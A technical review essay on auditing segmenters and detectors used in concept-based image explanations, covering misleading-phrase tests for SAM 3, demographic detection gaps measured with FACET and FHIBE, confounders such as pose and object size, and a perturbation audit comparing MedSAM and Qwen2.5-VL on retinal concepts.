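Liang and colleagues also tested a system in which GPT-5.5, a general AI model, uses SAM 3 as a tool. GPT-5.5 can send SAM 3 a phrase, examine the masks, and either choose among them or report that nothing matches, taking up to ten steps per phrase. The system reduced false acceptances from 21.2% to 13.5% overall and from 66.3% to 29.2% on material edits. The share of valid phrases accepted after material edits rose from about 42% to 91%, so the system isn't simply rejecting more phrases.

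On context edits, however, the false-positive rate rises from 7.9% to 12.0%. The system also accepts more valid phrases on these edits, about 99% instead of 94%, and IL-MCC still improves slightly, from 0.857 to 0.877. A developer concerned mainly about misleading backgrounds might prefer SAM 3 alone.

The verifier has an advantage in this comparison because it is instructed to check whether the concept "genuinely exists in the image", which is close to the distinction that the material edits test. SAM 3 receives only the phrase. The verifier may also try several phrases before answering, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of checking a finished mask.

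Carion and colleagues provide a cleaner test on ordinary images. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a language model that also accepts images, on human decisions about whether a mask was good and whether any objects were missing. Replacing SAM 3's presence score with one from this verifier raised cgF1 from 54.0 to 61.2, and removing the masks the verifier rejected raised cgF1 to 62.3. People scored 72.8. A verifier is also a pretrained component, so an auditor has to test it in the same way as the segmenter.

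### Confidence thresholds

In the CAFE tests, SAM 3 ran at its default confidence threshold of 0.5. For each of the other segmenters, Liang and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 and kept the one with the highest cgF1 for boxes on LVIS. The chosen thresholds were 0.20 for Grounded SAM 2 and OWLv2, and 0.15 for YOLO-World and OpenSeeD.

The procedure treats the systems alike, but a threshold that is best for ordinary photographs may be too low for plausible but wrong phrases. A higher threshold would reduce Grounded SAM 2's 94.5%, but it would also reject some valid phrases. The size of that trade-off is unknown because the sensitivity analysis varies only the IoU limit. Counting how often the valid phrase scores higher than the wrong one for the same image would need no threshold, and it would show whether Grounded SAM 2 can distinguish the phrases at all.

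Adjusting the threshold for a new kind of image doesn't reliably help either, and it can't recover a mask that the model never produced. In *Steering to the Point*, Zhaksylyk, Christmann and Fritz (2026) retuned the threshold with five annotated images per class on six datasets. The Dice score, which is twice the overlap of the predicted and true masks divided by the sum of their areas, rose on three datasets (for example, from 0.389 to 0.435 on aerial photographs) and fell on the other three (for example, from 0.351 to 0.267 on camouflaged animals).

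### From edited images to ordinary failures

CAFE is better suited to finding a weakness than to predicting how often it will matter. Its context edits place objects where they hardly ever occur, and half of its phrases are meant to mislead the model. Each image has only one edited object, so CAFE does not test cases such as a bronze horse standing beside a live one. It also scores only the edited images. Without results for the original photographs, we cannot tell how much of the 7.9% on context edits is due to the new background.

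HalluSegBench, a 2025 benchmark by Li, Juvekar and colleagues, compares a segmenter's output on paired images. According to Liang and colleagues, each photograph has a counterpart in which the named object is missing or replaced. The segmenter should outline the object in the first image and return nothing in the second. In CAFE, by contrast, the object is always present and only the name is wrong.

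Naming also seems to be a weakness on unedited photographs. In *TAG*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran an oracle test, which replaces one part of a model's output with the correct answer to see how much errors in that part lower the score. They used ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes, and measured mean IoU (mIoU), which is the IoU between the predicted and true pixels of each category, averaged over categories. SAM 3 scored 37.5. Zhu and colleagues then kept its regions but gave each one the category that covered most of its pixels in the human annotation, and the score rose to 84.7.

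The reverse test supplied perfect regions and used SAM 3's category scores to name them, which lowered the result on ADE20K. In one example, a mask that SAM 3 called "pillow" matched a cushion with an IoU of 93.2%. Such errors usually affect whole objects. In 16,281 of the 40,740 objects, SAM 3 gave the wrong category to more than half the pixels, and an average of 93.6% of the pixels in these objects were mislabeled.

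The 47.2 points are an upper limit on what better naming could achieve, since the relabelling uses the human answers. Zhu and colleagues' own method trains small additions to SAM 3 using lists of the categories in each image but no masks. It raised mIoU by 15.2 points, about a third of that limit.

Some naming errors would not mislead a reader. ADE20K has separate categories for "pillow" and "cushion", but a person might use either word. On 12 images with cushions, replacing the prompt "cushion" with "pillow" raised the IoU for cushions from 7.5% to 49.1%. An explanation that calls a cushion a pillow is hardly wrong, so an auditor should group near-synonyms before counting errors, or at least report near-synonym errors separately.

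### Missed objects under domain shift

Domain shift means that a model's new images differ from those it learned from. Zhaksylyk and colleagues divided the resulting errors into five types. If P is the predicted mask and G the true one, then

2|P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|) + Σ_k |E_k| / (|P| + |G|) = 1,

where E_k is the set of wrong pixels due to error type k. The first term is the Dice score, and the others show how much each type of error costs. The table combines the two kinds of boundary error, masks that are too small and masks that are too large. The first three rows are for SAM 3 and the last three for Medical-SAM3, a version adapted to medical scans.

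| Images | Dice | Object missed | Absent object found | Another annotated object marked | Boundary errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflaged animals | 0.351 | 0.573 | not applicable | not applicable | 0.075 |
| Rare objects | 0.545 | 0.352 | not applicable | 0.019 | 0.085 |
| Aerial photographs | 0.389 | 0.447 | not applicable | 0.040 | 0.124 |
| Abdominal CT | 0.553 | 0.045 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.118 |
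| Dental CT | 0.016 | 0.419 | 0.404 | 0.036 | 0.125 |
| MRI | 0.463 | 0.085 | 0.248 | 0.109 | 0.093 |

On the general photographs, SAM 3 mostly errs by returning nothing for an object that is there. CAFE's misleading phrases test for the opposite error. On the medical scans, false detections are a large part of the loss, so a report could name a structure that isn't in the image. The column for marking another object probably undercounts wrong names because it includes only annotated objects. If the model outlines an unannotated leaf instead of a camouflaged frog, the mistake counts as a boundary error.

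SAM 3 can often outline a camouflaged animal that it misses when given only a phrase. Adding a single click on the animal to the phrase raised the Dice score for camouflaged animals from 0.351 to 0.636. The click shows the model where the animal is, so the gain isn't evidence that the phrase alone could have worked.

### Paired prompts for an audit

An auditor can apply CAFE's design to ordinary photographs without editing them. For each image, the auditor gives the segmenter a phrase that applies, a similar phrase that doesn't, and a phrase for something absent from the image. If the photograph shows a bird with a red bill and its feet out of view, these might be "red bill", "orange bill" and "webbed feet". The wrong phrases should come from the concept list that the explanation system uses, and the threshold should also be the system's own. The auditor then reports the acceptance rate for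 each kind of phrase and, separately, the quality of the masks for valid phrases.

Absent concepts matter particularly because most concepts on a long list are absent from any one image. Suppose a system checks 100 concepts, of which 10 apply, and the segmenter accepts 94% of those 10 and 2% of the other 90. On average, the explanation then includes 9.4 correct concepts and 1.8 false ones, so 16% of its concepts are false. If the segmenter accepted 7.9% of the absent concepts, as SAM 3 does with the misleading phrases in context edits, 43% would be false.

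The sample can be smaller than CAFE. With 200 images and a false-positive rate of 20%, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish SAM 3 from Grounded SAM 2 but not to rank two similar models. If the error rate is high, the auditor can use the oracle test to find what to repair, by correcting the names, leaving the masks alone, and counting how many explanations change.

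The test needs repeating whenever somebody fine-tunes the segmenter. Zhaksylyk and colleagues adapted SAM 3 to aerial photographs with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, and compared it with their own method, which leaves the weights alone. The LoRA version was better at segmenting objects that were present, with a Dice score of 80.3% compared with 46.4%. But when given difficult phrases naming absent objects, it correctly returned nothing in only 16.3% of cases, compared with 78.6% for their method. A developer who tested only photographs containing the named object would have chosen LoRA and missed its false detections.

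## Measuring error gaps between groups of people

Tests with misleading phrases give one error rate for a whole set of images. When the images show people, an auditor also needs the error rate for each group, because a low average error rate can hide a gap between groups. Measuring that gap requires photographs of people whose group is known, but for years most auditors had to guess the group from the photograph.

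### Guessed attributes

*Segment Anything* compares SAM's masks across gender, age and skin tone, as annotators perceived them in the photographs. It simulates a user clicking on a person and measures the IoU between SAM's mask and the human-annotated one. With one click, the average IoU was 52.9% for the lightest of six skin tones and 56.7% for the darkest. These values are low mainly because one click is ambiguous (a click on a shirt can mean the shirt or its wearer). With three clicks, the averages were 91.0% and 91.2%.

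Kirillov and colleagues found no significant difference between skin tones, but the test could have missed a fairly large one. With one click, the 95% margins were 2.2 points for the lightest tone and 6.3 for the darkest, so the margin for the difference is √(2.2² + 6.3²) = 6.7 points. The true gap could range from 2.9 points in favour of the lightest tone to 10.5 in favour of the darkest. The click also gives SAM the person's location, so the test doesn't measure how often a pipeline would fail to find people in each group. Kirillov and colleagues acknowledge that biases may arise when SAM is part of a larger system, and they found signs of a gender gap when SAM segmented clothing.

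*FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) is a larger benchmark, covering 50,000 people in 32,000 photographs. Trained annotators drew a box around each person and recorded their apparent gender presentation, age group and skin tone. Three annotators judged skin tone on a ten-point scale. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector trained on COCO, found 98.4% of people with the lightest tone and 96.5% of those with the darkest. Although the gap is only 1.9 points, the detector missed people with the darkest tone more than twice as often (3.5% against 1.6%).

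At an IoU of 0.75, the rates were 85.0% and 80.4%, so more of the gap comes from badly placed boxes than from people the detector missed. The smaller gap affects an explanation that says only "a person", and the larger gap also matters if the system crops the box and describes the person's clothes.

The gap between groups can differ between a model's boxes and its masks. At the stricter IoU, Mask R-CNN's boxes matched 88.0% of people with stereotypically male attributes and 84.7% of those with stereotypically female attributes, while its masks matched 84.6% and 82.9%. For people whom annotators placed outside these two groups, the masks matched only 74.0%. FACET has only 95 such people, so the margin of error would be about nine points even if all of them had mask annotations.

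Guesses about people's attributes can also hide a gap. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the people in one group and 80% in another group of the same size. If annotators put a fifth of each group in the wrong one, the measured rates become 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 = 88% and 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 80 = 82%, so the measured gap is six points instead of ten. This assumes that annotators make mistakes at random. If poor light confuses both the annotators and the detector, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

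Gustafson and colleagues say that self-identification is preferable, but they were working with existing photographs. Guessed labels are still used for the same reason. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled perceived ethnicity and sex in 16,256 images from an older face collection, and found that detection was notably worse for Black people's faces.

### FHIBE and self-reported attributes

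*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, *Nature*, November 2025) introduces FHIBE, a benchmark of 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. All of them consented and can withdraw. They reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. Annotators drew the boxes and masks, because self-description offers no advantage there.

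Self-reported labels can record facts such as ancestry and pronouns that a photograph may not show, whereas an annotator can record only how someone looks. Skin tone is difficult to label either way. The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* reports agreement scores of only 0.53 and 0.48 for apparent skin tone between the labels from two data suppliers and those of the project's own specialists. Since each label is a single choice among six tones, the labels matched in about half of the cases. Agreement on face boxes was 0.98.

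Self-reports can also be false. FHIBE's suppliers paid more for hard-to-recruit groups, which gave people a reason to submit someone else's photographs. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 suspicious images. They then searched online for a random sample of 400 of the remaining people and found photographs of 14 (3.5%). They excluded these 14 but could not check everyone else this way. The collection cost about $760,000 in payments, quality control, legal work and software, which helps explain why guessed labels persist.

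### Scoring a detector by group

The FHIBE audit ran pretrained models without changing them. It scored each person's box or mask by average recall, the share of ten IoU thresholds (0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05) that the match reaches. A box with an IoU of 0.82 reaches the seven thresholds up to 0.80 and scores 0.7. A missed person scores 0. Average recall doesn't penalise detections of people who aren't there, so an auditor has to count those separately.

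The table gives the average recall for some of the groups. Faster R-CNN and DETR are detectors, and Mask R-CNN and Mask2Former are segmenters. The training images for all four came from COCO.

| Group | Images | Faster R-CNN | DETR | Mask R-CNN | Mask2Former |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She/her | 5,037 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| He/him | 5,825 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Darkest skin tone | 3,151 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
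| Lightest skin tone | 533 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Aged 18–29 | 6,057 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Aged 60 or over | 484 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| African ancestry | 5,249 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| European ancestry | 929 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Oceanian ancestry | 96 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Most of the gaps are between one and five points. People with the darkest skin have higher scores than people with the lightest, the reverse of FACET's result. People with Oceanian ancestry have by far the lowest scores, but these come from very few people. In FHIBE's set of aligned face crops for identity checks, 55 images of people with Oceanian ancestry show only 11 individuals.

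Face detectors have larger gaps, which vary by model. MTCNN, an older face detector, had an average recall of 0.64 for people of African ancestry and 0.71 for people of Asian ancestry. RetinaFace scored 0.80 for both groups. Replacing MTCNN with RetinaFace would remove this gap, but RetinaFace has large gaps between narrower groups.

### Testing whether a gap is real

Xiang and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test to decide which gaps were statistically significant. The test compares every score in one group with every score in the other and counts how often the first group's score is higher, with each tie counted as half. If the groups are alike, this should happen about half the time.

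An auditor who makes many comparisons will find some differences by chance. The usual limit is a probability of 0.05, and the Bonferroni correction divides it by the number of comparisons. Six skin tones make 15 pairs, so a pair counts as different only if its probability is below 0.05/15 = 0.0033. The analysis also left out groups with fewer than ten people. For each attribute, it then reported the largest significant gap as

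D = 1 − (median score of the worst group) / (median score of the best group).

D can make a small difference look large. For Faster R-CNN, the largest significant skin-tone gap is 0.10, between the second-lightest and second-darkest tones, yet both groups have an average recall of 0.91. This is probably because one person's score can only be a multiple of 0.1 from 0 to 1, so the medians move in steps too. Medians of 0.9 and 1.0 give a D of exactly 0.10. Many of the other reported gaps for detection and segmentation, such as 0.11 and 0.12, match a one-step difference between lower medians. An auditor should therefore report averages with margins of error alongside D.

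The description suggests that the test also counts each image as a separate observation, although FHIBE has about six images per main participant. A detector that does poorly on one photograph of a person may do poorly on the others, so counting them separately would overstate the evidence. With six images per person and a correlation of 0.2 between their scores, the variance of the average is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2 times what independent images would give, so 600 images give an average only as precise as 300 independent images would. Averaging each person's scores before running the test avoids the problem.

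Small groups make real gaps hard to detect. An auditor needs about 680 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 90% from one of 85%. Combining pronoun, age, detailed ancestry and skin tone divides FHIBE into 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images per group. An auditor can't rule out a serious gap in a group that small. For the same reason, people who review a system in use need to look at enough cases from small groups.

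### Pose, distance and other confounders

People's activity affects detection more than their demographic group does. Faster R-CNN's D was 0.30 between people hugging and people photographed alone, and 0.20 between people swimming and people standing. Mask R-CNN's D was 0.33 between people playing an instrument and people brushing their teeth. The boxes of two people hugging had a median overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.03 for one person handing something to another. If that overlap is an IoU, OCB's overlap limit of 0.5 would remove one person in about half of the hugs, even with perfect boxes.

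Pose becomes a confounder when it differs between groups. If one group's photographs show more hugging, that group will have a lower score even if the detector treats everyone alike. Distance can have the same effect. Suppose a detector finds the following shares of people:

| | Near the camera | Far away | Share far away | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 95% | 70% | 20% | 90% |
| Group B | 94% | 66% | 50% | 80% |

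The overall gap is ten points. If half of group A were also far away, its rate would be 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 70 = 82.5%. The gap would then be 2.5 points, so distance accounts for three quarters of the original gap.

*ICON²* (Sudhakar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) measured this kind of effect with driving photographs from New York. It compared low-, middle- and high-income neighbourhoods, so the results are about places rather than the people in them. Faster R-CNN's average precision for cars was 48.7 in low-income areas, 49.6 in middle-income areas and 53.2 in high-income areas, a standard deviation of 2.38 across the three groups. Photographs from poorer areas contained more small cars, which are harder to detect.

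To find likely confounders, Sudhakar and colleagues calculated the score each area would have if only one factor mattered:

expected score of area a = Σ_e P(e | a) × AP_e,

where P(e | a) is the share of the area's cars in size class e, and AP_e is the detector's precision for that class over all areas. If the expected scores differ widely, size could explain much of the gap. They then compared areas separately within each size class. The average standard deviation fell from 2.38 to 1.20, so holding size equal removed about half of the spread. Holding the time of day equal left it at 2.38, which suggests that darkness was not the cause.

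The same adjustment had the opposite effect for pedestrians. Their scores ranged from 38.6 in low-income areas to 29.7 in high-income ones, and holding size equal raised the standard deviation from 4.80 to 5.89, so differences in size had masked part of the gap. Adjusting instead for how much of each pedestrian was hidden lowered the original standard deviation only slightly, to 4.45. Sudhakar and colleagues could adjust for only one factor at a time because combinations of factors left too few examples.

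Confounding may also explain why FHIBE and FACET disagree about skin tone. Xiang and colleagues trained random forests on FHIBE's annotations to predict a detector's score, and found that the number of visible body points mattered for Faster R-CNN. Among images with many visible points, they found no significant difference between skin tones, and they conclude that most of the gap comes from partly hidden bodies. This is plausible, but a real difference is also less likely to be significant in this subset because it is smaller than the full collection. The size of the remaining gap and its margin of error would be better evidence.

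An adjusted gap helps to identify the cause, but the unadjusted gap measures what people experience. In the example with groups A and B, a fifth of group B is missing from the explanations whatever the reason. Adjustment can also hide errors linked to a trait that is more common in one group. RetinaFace did worse for people who use he/him, partly because more of them were bald. Comparing only people with visible hair would shrink the gap, but the detector would still have trouble with the bald people in that group. An auditor should report both figures and use the adjusted one to choose a remedy. If small objects are the cause, Sudhakar and colleagues recommend a detector that handles them better.

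Gaps can remain after adjusting for confounding factors. After such an adjustment, SAM and segmenters made for medical images still had significant gaps between demographic groups on MRI and CT scans of organs from more than 1,000 healthy people. The location of errors on the organ also differed between groups. Two groups can therefore have the same overlap score but different errors, which matters if an explanation describes the shape of one part of the organ's edge.

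### From a missed person to a missing concept

Suppose an explanation system finds each person and then lists what they are wearing or carrying. The share of a person's visible items that reaches the explanation is

P(person found) × P(item named, given that the person was found).

If these probabilities are 0.98 and 0.90 for one group, its explanations include 88% of the items. If they are 0.90 and 0.80 for another group, its explanations include 72%. When the second group makes up a tenth of the people, the overall figure is 87%, which gives almost no indication of that group's lower share.

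When a detector misses a person, the explanation can also be false. For example, an "Occupied Interior" image in COCOLogic can be classified as "Empty Seat". If a detector that misses one group more often also labels the training images, as in VLG-CBM, the finished classifier could learn to overlook that group's concepts.

A detector may find someone when searching for a "person" but miss them when searching for a more specific category, such as "backpacker". At an IoU of 0.5, Detic, a detector that accepts any category name, found 55.3% of the backpackers who looked under 25 but only 35.3% of those who looked over 65. Gustafson and colleagues chose this category because its gap was among the largest, so the difference isn't typical. This age gap is about ten times the gap they found between skin tones when detecting people in general.

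Concept scores can differ between groups even when every box is correct. OCB takes its scores from CLIP, and Xiang and colleagues found that CLIP disproportionately associated people of African ancestry with outdoor scenes. Hiding the person made CLIP more accurate on indoor photographs and less accurate on outdoor ones. A person's presence therefore seems to make CLIP more likely to label a scene as outdoor, and the effect was strongest for people of African ancestry. An explanation built on these scores could list "outdoor" for someone sitting in an office.

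The claim that detection gaps lead to worse explanations for some groups is an inference, because the audits with FHIBE, FACET and SAM scored boxes, masks and labels but did not build explanations from them. The effect could also be smaller in a pipeline such as OCB, which uses whole-image scores, than in one that relies on boxes alone.

FHIBE could support a direct test because its masks cover 28 categories, including bags, headwear and eyewear. Sony AI, which runs the project, allows the dataset to be used only for evaluating and reducing bias, and this test would qualify. An auditor would run the whole explanation system and record, for each group, how often it mentions a visible bag. The auditor would then replace the detector's boxes with human-annotated ones and count again. With the probabilities in the example above, the gap between the two groups would fall from 16 points to 10.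 The detector would therefore account for six points and naming items for the other 10.

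## Perturbing retinal images to test two sources of concepts

Replacing a detector's boxes with human-annotated ones shows how much of a pipeline's error comes from the detector. A perturbation test keeps the component and changes the image. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) hid parts of retinal photographs and recorded how the scores for three concepts changed: lesions (damaged areas), blood vessels and the optic disc (the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye).

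Mollapour and colleagues compared two sources of concept scores, MedSAM and Qwen2.5-VL. MedSAM, which Ma, He and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Segment anything in medical images*, is a version of SAM fine-tuned on medical images. Qwen2.5-VL is a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words. Mollapour and colleagues conclude that neither source is better on every measure. That is probably right, but some of the numbers supporting it are unreliable.

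### One photograph in seven regions

The audit divides a photograph into about seven regions with SLIC. It makes 50 copies, each with a different set of regions painted black, and runs the concept source on every copy. For each concept, it records the shift, which is the original score minus the new one.

Suppose MedSAM's optic disc score is 0.90 for the whole photograph. Blacking out the disc's region lowers the score to 0.15, a shift of 0.75. Blacking out only a region at the edge lowers it to 0.88, a shift of 0.02, and blacking out both lowers it to 0.13, a shift of 0.77.

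Copies closer to the original get a larger weight w, using a formula of the same form as LIME's. But the distance is measured between the encodings that a separate image model produces for the copy and the original.

The audit then fits a surrogate, a simple model that predicts the shift from the list of hidden regions. LIME's surrogate is linear, but this audit uses XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees and can therefore represent a score that falls only when two particular regions are both hidden.

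Seven regions are too few to separate the concepts well. The large vessels converge on the optic disc, so hiding the disc also hides part of the vessels. However, seven regions allow only 127 patterns with at least one region visible. An auditor could run them all with about two and a half times the computation and calculate each region's average effect without a surrogate.

### The five measures

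- Attribution accuracy compares the regions that the surrogate ranks as important with reference labels for the regions that contain the concept.
- Fidelity measures how well the surrogate predicts the shifts, mainly by R², the share of their variation that it accounts for.
- Faithfulness is the correlation between how strongly a copy disturbs the concept's regions and how far the concept's score moves.
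- Stability is the overlap between the explanations before and after someone adds a date or a hospital logo to the photograph. It uses the Jaccard index, which is IoU applied to lists of items.
- Consistency is how little a concept's importance varies when the audit repeats the analysis of an unchanged photograph.

Faithfulness has a narrower meaning here than usual. The test checks whether the "vessel" score depends on the vessels, but not whether any diagnosis depends on that score.

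### Results for lesions, vessels and the optic disc

Mollapour and colleagues made 2,000 altered copies of 40 photographs, ten from each of four public collections (HRF, APTOS 2019, ODIR-5K and IDRiD). They also tried Google's Gemini but had to drop it, apparently because so many queries with altered medical images triggered the provider's restrictions. Auditors of other commercial models could have the same problem.

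Half of Qwen's attribution results are unusable. For HRF and APTOS, 22 of its 24 accuracy and F1 values match, to four decimal places, the fidelity values that the same paper reports for APTOS and ODIR-5K. The most likely cause is a copying error. The first row of the table therefore covers only ODIR-5K and IDRiD, while the other rows are averages over all four collections. Each cell gives MedSAM's result first and Qwen's second.

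| Measure | Lesions | Blood vessels | Optic disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution (AUROC) | 0.34 / 0.52 | 0.77 / 0.54 | 0.42 / 0.50 |
| Fidelity (weighted R²) | 0.89 / 0.47 | 0.77 / 0.40 | 0.85 / 0.66 |
| Faithfulness (correlation) | 0.55 / 0.28 | 0.37 / 0.61 | 0.44 / 0.27 |
| Stability with a date | 0.49 / 0.99 | 0.68 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.59 |
| Stability with a logo | 0.42 / 0.84 | 0.39 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.49 |
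| Consistency (standard deviation) | 0.005 / 0.006 | 0.006 / 0.008 | 0.003 / 0.009 |

Guessing gives an AUROC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.5. MedSAM's advantage in spatial attribution is clear only for vessels. Its lesion rankings are worse than guessing in all four collections, and Qwen's rankings are close to guessing for all three concepts.

Qwen's vessel score responds more reliably to hidden vessels than MedSAM's. Its correlation is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold in all four collections. The paper tests 24 correlations for each distance measure, so the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.0021. Only Qwen's vessel results for ODIR-5K and IDRiD and MedSAM's lesion result for APTOS remain significant.

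A simpler explanation for Qwen's vessel result is that Qwen may report vessels less confidently just because the picture is mostly black. Vessels run through most of the retina, so a copy with more of the vessels hidden usually has more of everything hidden. An auditor could test whether the vessel score follows the hidden vessels more closely than it follows the total hidden area.

The stability scores also need a chance baseline. The values 0.25, 0.43, 0.67 and 1.00 recur in the results, and they match the overlap between two lists of five regions that have two, three, four or five in common. If the explanations are lists of five, two random lists would overlap by 0.57 on average in an image with seven regions, or 0.47 with eight. MedSAM's stability for lesions and Qwen's for the optic disc would then be close to chance.

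Every standard deviation is below 0.02, so consistency hardly distinguishes the two sources. The test is also easy to pass, since a plain grid gave the most repeatable rankings on the scanned documents.

### The boxes given to MedSAM

Like the original SAM, MedSAM does not name what it segments, so the name "optic disc" comes from the person or program that drew its box prompt. Mollapour and colleagues describe the format of Qwen's prompt but not how they chose MedSAM's boxes.

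If the boxes came from expert outlines, the comparison favours MedSAM, which was given the location of each concept while Qwen had to find it. Such boxes are common in research. Ma and colleagues trained MedSAM with boxes taken from expert outlines and shifted by up to 20 pixels. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Medical Segment Anything Model (MedSAM)*. One of these, on chest scans, used boxes from slightly altered true masks and reached a Dice score of 99.1%. The reviewers found that Dice scores vary by 5–15% with the prompt.

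The boxes also affect what the perturbation test measures. If the box stays over the optic disc after the disc's region turns black, MedSAM still receives the disc's location. If another model draws a new box for every perturbed copy, errors in those boxes may cause a fall in the score. An auditor should report where the boxes came from and repeat the test with boxes that would be available when the system is in use.

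Vessels are a particularly doubtful case. Ma and colleagues excluded branching structures from MedSAM's data and list vessels among its weaknesses, partly because arteries and veins share the same bounding box in a retinal photograph. *Beyond Sparse Prompts* (2026) adds that point prompts are hard to place reliably on vessels and that SAM's decoder loses thin branches.

Yet MedSAM gets its best attribution score on vessels. This is possible because the audit scores whole regions, so a mask that misses every thin branch can still lead to the right region. The reported retinal results don't include how well MedSAM's masks match expert outlines. An auditor could measure this for vessels on DRIVE, a public set of retinal photographs made for vessel segmentation.

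### What an R² of 0.85 measures

MedSAM's main result is an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.51 for Qwen. The weighted version is

R² = 1 − Σ w(Δ − Δ̂)² / Σ w(Δ − Δ̄)²,

where Δ is a copy's actual shift, Δ̂ is the surrogate's prediction and Δ̄ is the weighted average shift. In the example above, the shifts were 0.75, 0.02 and 0.77. If the surrogate predicts 0.70, 0.05 and 0.75, and the weights are equal, R² is 1 − 0.0038/0.365 = 0.99.

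This formula does not use the true location of the optic disc. If MedSAM had mistaken a bright lesion for the disc, hiding that region could produce the same three shifts and the same R². A "vessel" score that measured only the photograph's average brightness would do even better, because blacking out regions changes brightness very predictably.

The lesion results show that this is a practical problem. For MedSAM, lesions have the highest fidelity, 0.89, and the worst attribution. The surrogate imitates the lesion score well, but the regions that drive the score tend not to be those labelled as containing lesions. The labels may partly explain this mismatch, since Mollapour and colleagues leave clinician-checked reference annotations to future work.

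R² also depends on the audit's settings. The 0.85 comes from using the Wasserstein distance between encodings. With cosine distance, MedSAM's R² is 0.65 in the paper's summary but averages 0.75 in its detailed results, while Qwen's stays at 0.51.

The results also depend on whether the surrogate has already seen the test copies, because a flexible model can memorise 50 examples with seven inputs each. The paper reports results on held-out copies only for a smaller experiment, which varied the contrast of one photograph and covered up to 3% of the retina's width. In that experiment, R² for the optic disc was sometimes negative, meaning that the surrogate did worse than always predicting the average shift.

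The experiment includes no diagnostic model, so even correct concepts and a perfect surrogate could not explain a diagnosis. Mollapour and colleagues acknowledge that high fidelity does not prove that a concept caused a model's output. To test causation, an auditor would need to change one concept score in a classifier that uses these scores and see whether the diagnosis changes.

### When the measures disagree

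Averaging the five measures to choose between MedSAM and Qwen would hide the fact that some depend on others. Attribution accuracy, stability and consistency all rely on importances from the surrogate, so they mean little when the surrogate fits badly. For vessels in ODIR-5K, Qwen's stability is a perfect 1.00 with both the date and the logo, but its weighted R² is only 0.05, so the unchanging explanation accounts for almost none of the score's behaviour.

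Qwen's near-random attribution may have the same cause. The surrogate's weighted R² is about 0.4 to 0.65, so the result could reflect a poor approximation of Qwen rather than Qwen's own behavior. Faithfulness avoids this problem because it uses the observed shifts directly.

A score can also be stable because it doesn't depend on the image. Qwen's lesion explanations barely change when someone adds a date, but its lesion score also changes only slightly when lesions disappear. A model that output "lesion present" for every photograph would be stable too. Stability should therefore count in a concept's favour only after the concept has passed a faithfulness test.

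The choice also depends on what the explanation will show. If it outlines vessels for a doctor, location matters most and MedSAM is the better candidate, provided its outlines match expert ones. If it only indicates whether vessels are visible, Qwen's stronger response may matter more. Neither source has been shown to locate lesions correctly, so a developer should test either one further before using it for them.

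### Random baselines and a second fill

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) includes two controls that the retinal audit lacks. It tests heatmaps for classifiers of wafer maps, which are diagrams showing the failed chips on a silicon disc. An auditor first decides what the explanation is for and checks the classifier's accuracy. The auditor then measures the heatmap's faithfulness, compares it with that of a random ranking of pixels, and repeats the test with a different way of filling the hidden pixels.

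Two methods produced the heatmaps. Grad-CAM uses gradients to estimate which locations in a late layer raise the predicted class's score. Attention Rollout combines the attention weights from all the layers of a transformer to estimate how much each image patch contributes. The table gives both methods' scores on the deletion test, which here hides pixels instead of segments. Lower scores are better, and each value comes from 198 wafer maps.

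| Classifier and heatmap | Zero fill | Random order, zero fill | Blur fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 with CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.681 |

For the classifiers in the last two rows, Grad-CAM scores near 0.5, about the same as a random order. Its heatmaps for ResNet18 show almost the same blob in the upper left of every wafer. DenseNet121's heatmaps still score 0.89 out of 1 for stability, among the highest of the four. As with Qwen's lesion explanations, high stability is misleading here, as the comparison with the random baseline shows.

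The classifiers do rely on pixels that a better method can find. RISE, which hides random parts of the image 4,000 times and records the classifier's confidence, had deletion scores between 0.09 and 0.13 for all four classifiers.

Which heatmap ranks best depends on what replaces the hidden pixels. With zero fill, Attention Rollout is clearly ahead. With blur fill, it falls to third and ResNet18's Grad-CAM comes first. Jia and colleagues defend zero fill for wafer maps, where zero is the background value, and suggest that blurring may leave enough of a small defect for the classifier to recognise. Even so, an auditor who used only one fill would miss that the ranking depends on this choice. Interpreting the blur results fully would also require a random baseline with blur fill.

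Jia and colleagues also found that location and faithfulness conflicted on photographs of manufactured objects. The ViT-Tiny heatmaps matched the marked defects best, with an IoU of 0.244 compared with 0.133 for ResNet18, but had the worst deletion score, 0.770 compared with 0.413. These results come from one training run per classifier. All the IoU values are low partly because each heatmap highlighted half of the image, so even a fully highlighted defect covering a tenth of the image would have an IoU of only 0.2.

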